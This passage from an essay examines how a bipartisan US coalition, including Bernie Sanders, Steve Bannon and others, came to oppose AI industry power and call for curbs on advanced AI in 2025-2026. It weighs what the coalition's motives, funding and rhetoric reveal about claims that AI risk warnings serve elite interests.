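The American left and right had already worked together on AI that summer, for reasons that had little to do with extinction. A clause in Trump's 2025 budget bill would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opposition from Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the clause would undo a child-protection law she had just helped pass. Seventeen Republican governors objected that it took away the states' power to protect their citizens. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

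Ted Cruz had strongly backed that clause, so his alarm in September 2026 is more interesting than it would be from Sanders. People tend to be persuasive when they speak against their usual position, as in the experiment with the prosecutor and the criminal. But one remark doesn't commit him to anything, and a vote for a strict law would be better evidence that he had changed his mind.

On 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, Sanders and Bannon appeared one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people attended. Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers", but said the technology companies should not be free to do as they like. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026)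 reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

The two men agreed about the companies but little else. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to send all Chinese nationals in American laboratories back to China and restrict exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge. A treaty would need inspectors and scientists from both countries to work together for years, so Bannon's policy would make Sanders's much harder to carry out. So far, the coalition has had more success blocking legislation than agreeing on its own. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because he thought China would then overtake the United States.

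### Does the wider coalition weaken the elite framing?

The coalition makes it harder to claim that everyone who warns of AI risk does so for commercial gain. Neither Sanders nor Bannon has an AI company to advertise, and the laws that Sanders proposes would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, so a wish to raise share prices can't explain what they say. Both men do gain something from attacking unpopular billionaires, so their motives aren't pure either.

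These politicians add much less to the evidence that the danger is real. Common Dreams reports that in November Sanders cited Hinton to support his case, and Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies would have to warn Congress before it acted. Politicians who rely on insiders' warnings are like Dan in the information cascade example. They make agreement look wider, but anyone judging whether the danger is real still has to examine what the insiders know.

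Technology money also helped build the coalition. The Future of Life Institute organised both the 2025 statement and the Pro-Human Assembly. The institute had early support from Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A critic can fairly say that a few rich technologists still fund the coalition's platform, but they didn't create its members' anger. Bannon and Greene opposed the ban on state laws because of their own politics, and three in four voters of each party already saw AI as a possible threat to humanity in 2023.

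The coalition has also turned the elite framing against AI developers. Sanders told the Assembly that "a handful of the richest people in the world" were making nearly all the decisions about AI, according to Common Dreams. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative shares Sanders's alarm about "unaccountable tech oligarchs". They see building superintelligence as the elite pursuit, and the danger to humanity as one more reason to take the decision away from the people building it. Trump and Sacks, meanwhile, use hostility to elites to argue that the danger is made up. Since people on both sides now accuse the other of serving an elite, listeners can no longer use the accusation to decide which side to believe.

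Some critics accept only part of this. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and public debate to stop "taking its cues from the AI industry". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says that no superintelligence is coming and that the risk is the "technofascists" who control the software. She can share a platform with Sanders against the companies without believing the warning.

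It isn't known whether the new spokesmen persuade people the old ones didn't. When the research firm Engagious told conservatives that Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried about AI, it failed to convince them. Researchers could repeat the test with the same script, replacing those three names with Bannon's.
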